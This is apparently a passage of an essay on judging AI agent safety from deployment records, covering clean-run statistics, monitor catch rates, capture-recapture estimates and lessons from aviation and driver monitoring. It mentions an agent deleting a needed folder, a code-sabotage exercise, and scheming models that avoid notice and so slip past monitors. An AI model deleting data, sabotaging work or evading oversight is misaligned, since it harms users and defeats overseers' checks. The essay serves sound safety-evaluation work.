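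The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), by an engineer who spent decades testing computer chips and self-driving cars, proposes a way to test beyond the known incidents. Testers would first map the kinds of situation that could cause trouble, recording where an instruction came from, whether the action is reversible, and how far into the run the conflict arises. They would then generate new cases at random for each part of the map. A check independent of the monitor would count what the monitor missed.

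The blog also found a gap in the public tests for OpenAI's Model Spec. The tests included 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions take priority, but none for the clause on authority that a user delegates to outside material. The GitHub case depended on that clause. OpenAI also has internal tests, so the real gap may be smaller.

Replaying the deletion of `output_final` would show the bank that the fix protects that folder. New cases would vary the folder names, the error messages and the wording of the request. The bank should keep some of these cases from the engineers who write the fix.

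The final check on safeguards is how they perform in real use. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is stronger evidence of safety if there were many runs and the monitor would have caught most evasions.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every run has the same small probability p of a harmful event, and that the outcome of one run does not affect another. The chance that n runs all pass without a harmful event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). A higher p makes a clean record less likely. The chance falls to 5% when

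e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. For 10 million clean runs, the upper bound is 3 in 10 million.

This assumes that somebody would have noticed every harmful event. If the monitor catches only a fraction r of them, the events it can detect happen at a rate of rp. The calculation then limits rp to 3/n, which gives

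p ≤ 3/(rn), approximately

With 10 million clean runs and a monitor that catches half of all harmful events, the upper bound on the rate of harmful events is 6 in 10 million runs. If the monitor cannot recognise a certain kind of event at all, its detection rate for that kind is zero, and no number of clean runs can show that such events are rare.

The bank would therefore need about 6 million clean runs to support its claim of fewer than one harmful deletion in a million runs. If the monitor detected one deletion, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the bank would need about 9.5 million runs. A single failure makes this kind of claim harder to support but does not refute it.

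The same formula shows how many clean runs are needed to confirm that a fix worked. If the old agent deleted needed files once in 100,000 runs, the bank would need about 600,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. A first week without such deletions is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes ways of judging AI that controls robots, lists four reasons other than safety why no harm might be recorded: limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance. The formula allows for chance and limited use through n, and for incomplete detection through r, but it doesn't allow for caution. If programmers at the bank give the agent only easy jobs, the clean record covers only those.

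Repeated runs can also make a record seem to contain more evidence than it does. Suppose the 10 million runs consist of 100,000 different tasks, each run 100 times. If the agent nearly always handles a given task the same way, the repeats add very little information. The bank should then use a figure close to 100,000 for n, which makes the upper bound about 100 times higher.

### When the model or its use changes

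The formula also assumes that p stays the same. When the bank installs a new version of the model, the old runs show how often the old version failed, so the count for the new one starts at zero. The same happens when the bank gives the agent a new kind of work. This table assumes that the monitor always catches half of all harmful events.

| What the claim is about | Clean runs that count | Upper bound per 10 million runs |
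|---|---|---|
| The old version doing its usual work | 10,000,000 | 6 |
| The new version after its first day | 50,000 | 1,200 |
| The old version's first jobs on a live customer database | 20,000 | 3,000 |

The bounds are higher because the bank knows little about the new version so far, and they are not evidence that it is 200 times more dangerous. The monitor's catch rate may also have changed, for example because the new model writes down less of its reasoning, so the bank would have to measure r again.

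The bank can still argue that the old version's record is relevant to the new version if both behave alike when they continue the same saved conversations. But the safety case then depends on how similar the versions are, and a few thousand conversations may not reveal a difference that appears once in a million runs. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raise the related problem that developers deliberately improve some of the abilities that DeepMind argues the model lacks, because a model that understands its situation is also more useful.

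The bank might not know that its count should restart. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company can update without telling the application's owner. Contracts could require notice of each change. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. For the bank, the conditions could include the model version, the agent's permissions and the types of task. Software could check these against the logs every day and withdraw the claim if any had changed.

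### Estimating what the monitor missed

All these calculations need a value for r. Staff reports can help to estimate it because they are a second way of finding the same events. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some of the fish they catch, then count how many marked fish appear in a later catch.

Suppose staff report 40 harmful events in a year and the monitor finds 200. When analysts compare the lists, 32 events are on both. The monitor therefore found 32 of the 40 events that staff reported, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the other events, its 200 finds are 80% of the total:

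40 × 200 / 32 = 250

The two lists together contain 208 different events (40 + 200 − 32), so staff and the monitor both missed about 42 of the estimated 250. Because the 80% is based on only 40 reports, its uncertainty alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from 220 to 310.

The method assumes that staff are no more likely to report events the monitor detects than events it misses. This is often untrue, because some events are easy for both to notice. Suppose there were really 600 harmful events that year, of which 200 were easy to notice, such as deleted folders, and 400 were hard to notice, such as small errors in a spreadsheet.

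| | Conspicuous events | Quiet events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Found by the monitor | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Reported by staff | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| On both lists | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The bottom three totals are the same as before, so the estimate would again be 250. But this time staff and the monitor both missed 392 events instead of 42, and the analysts couldn't tell that from the two lists. They could look for the problem by estimating each kind of event separately, or by adding a source that picks up different kinds of events, such as customers' requests to restore files from backups.

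Other mistakes can push the estimate up. If staff know that the monitor looks for deletions and report only other problems, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. The same happens when removing details from the reports leaves analysts unable to match them to the monitor's alerts. Analysts also have to remove false alarms from the monitor's list before they calculate the estimate.

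OpenAI said that the monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged every case that employees reported. This result can support a lower bound on the monitor's catch rate, but not the formula's implausible estimate that the monitor missed nothing. IT Brief UK doesn't give the number of reported cases, but suppose there were 20. A monitor that catches a fraction r of such cases would catch all 20 with probability r²⁰, which is 5% when r is about 0.86. Catching all 20 would therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the monitor catches at least about 86% of events of that kind. With only five cases, the figure would be 55%.

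The 86% figure comes from events that an employee noticed. A scheming model would be trying not to be noticed, so the figure should not be combined with the monitor's clean record on scheming to calculate how rare scheming is. OpenAI tested its monitor more directly in an exercise in which an agent tries to sabotage code. The monitor scored perfectly, though the company said that the exercise was easier for it than real work in several respects.

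### Whether flight data programmes made flying safer

Proposals to copy the airlines' programmes assume that those programmes work. There is fairly good evidence that the programmes reduce the hazards they measure, but much weaker evidence that they reduce accidents.

Aviation Today's *Air Safety and the Coefficient of Fiction* (2000) gives two examples from United Airlines. Crews were extending the wing flaps at too high a speed on 3.4% of flights, and this fell to 0.3% after the airline began analysing its data. On its new Airbus A320s, both pilots were moving their controls at the same time on 1.44% of flights, which fell to 0.4% in three months. United's head of safety credited the analysis programme. Newer aircraft or gradual progress can't easily explain such large, quick changes, though pilots may have been getting used to the A320 anyway.

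Smaller improvements are easier to misread. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that in a programme for business jets, the share of flights on which the aircraft crossed some limit fell by 38%, from 20.7% in the second quarter of 2008 to 12.8% in late 2009. But the average from the start of the programme to the end of 2008 was 15.8%, so the comparison began from an unusually bad quarter. Measured from the average, the fall was 19%. Rates kept falling until 2011, but more operators were joining, and some of the change may be due to differences between the new operators and the existing ones. The Foundation also remained concerned that crews were landing after unstable approaches when they should have gone around.

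A fall in exceedances matters only if exceedances are connected to accidents, as unstable approaches are. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, by the airlines' trade association IATA, finds that an unstable approach contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. Halving the number of unstable approaches would probably prevent some such accidents, but not necessarily 13% of them, because the unstable approaches that remain could be the most dangerous ones.

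Chris Hart, then responsible for system safety at the FAA, reported accident rates for 1990 to 1996. Airlines that had analysed flight data for more than 14 years had about a sixth of the world's average rate and half the rate of US airlines, which had no such programmes for most or all of that time. Hart warned against concluding that the programmes caused the difference. Airlines with programmes may have had newer aircraft and flown more often under radar control, and those that already cared most about safety may have been the first to adopt the programmes.

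Later evidence supports these doubts. According to Airbus' *Fatal Accidents*, each new generation of airliner has had a lower fatal accident rate. In the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011), 30 of the 56 US airlines with more than 15 aircraft had a programme to analyse flight data, compared with 3 of the 38 smaller ones. Airlines without a programme most often said that they were too small, that it cost too much, or that their aircraft were too old or lacked the equipment. A simple comparison of airlines with and without programmes would therefore partly compare large airlines flying modern jets with small ones flying old aircraft.

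Comparisons over time have a similar problem. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has halved about every ten years for five decades. The decline began long before the FAA started its trial in 1995. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (FAA, 2018) reports that US deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over 20 years. Halving every decade would have cut them by only 75%, so progress in the United States may have sped up. But deaths vary greatly from year to year, and the FAA credits several programmes that ran at the same time, including voluntary reporting, data sharing between airlines and changes to its own inspections.

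Accidents are also too rare for most airlines to learn much from their own records. The GAO's report uses a loss rate of 2 aircraft per million departures. By the 3/n rule, an airline would need 1.5 million departures without a loss to show that its rate was lower, which would take seven and a half years at 200,000 departures a year. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* describes an overwhelming consensus among researchers that accident rates are of little use for distinguishing between individual airlines. Even in the early financial case for flight data, the FAA's contractor used a hypothetical cut in accident costs of only 1%. That cut made up a tenth of the projected savings for a fleet of 50 aircraft, and the rest came from fuel and engine maintenance.

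Road transport has better-controlled evidence, because crashes are common and fleets are easier to compare. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* covers 840 vehicles, 270 with recorders, and matches each fleet that used recorders with a similar one. It estimates that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20% on average, though the effect depended on the type of transport and the fleet's earlier safety record. *Using in-vehicle data monitors to reduce risky driving* reports a randomised trial in which sales representatives took fewer risks after receiving feedback on their recorded driving, while the control group did not change significantly.

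These studies are some evidence that recording and feedback also help pilots. They are less relevant to AI, because the drivers knew about the recorders and could choose to be more careful. An AI agent usually improves only if an engineer changes it or its surroundings.

AI companies could, however, test their programmes more rigorously than airlines can. A company could give customers a new safeguard in random order and compare those who have it with those still waiting. If harmful deletions happen once in 100,000 runs and the safeguard prevents half of them, there would be about 100 deletions in 10 million runs without it and 50 in 10 million runs with it. Even a monitor that caught half of the deletions in each group would very probably reveal the difference.
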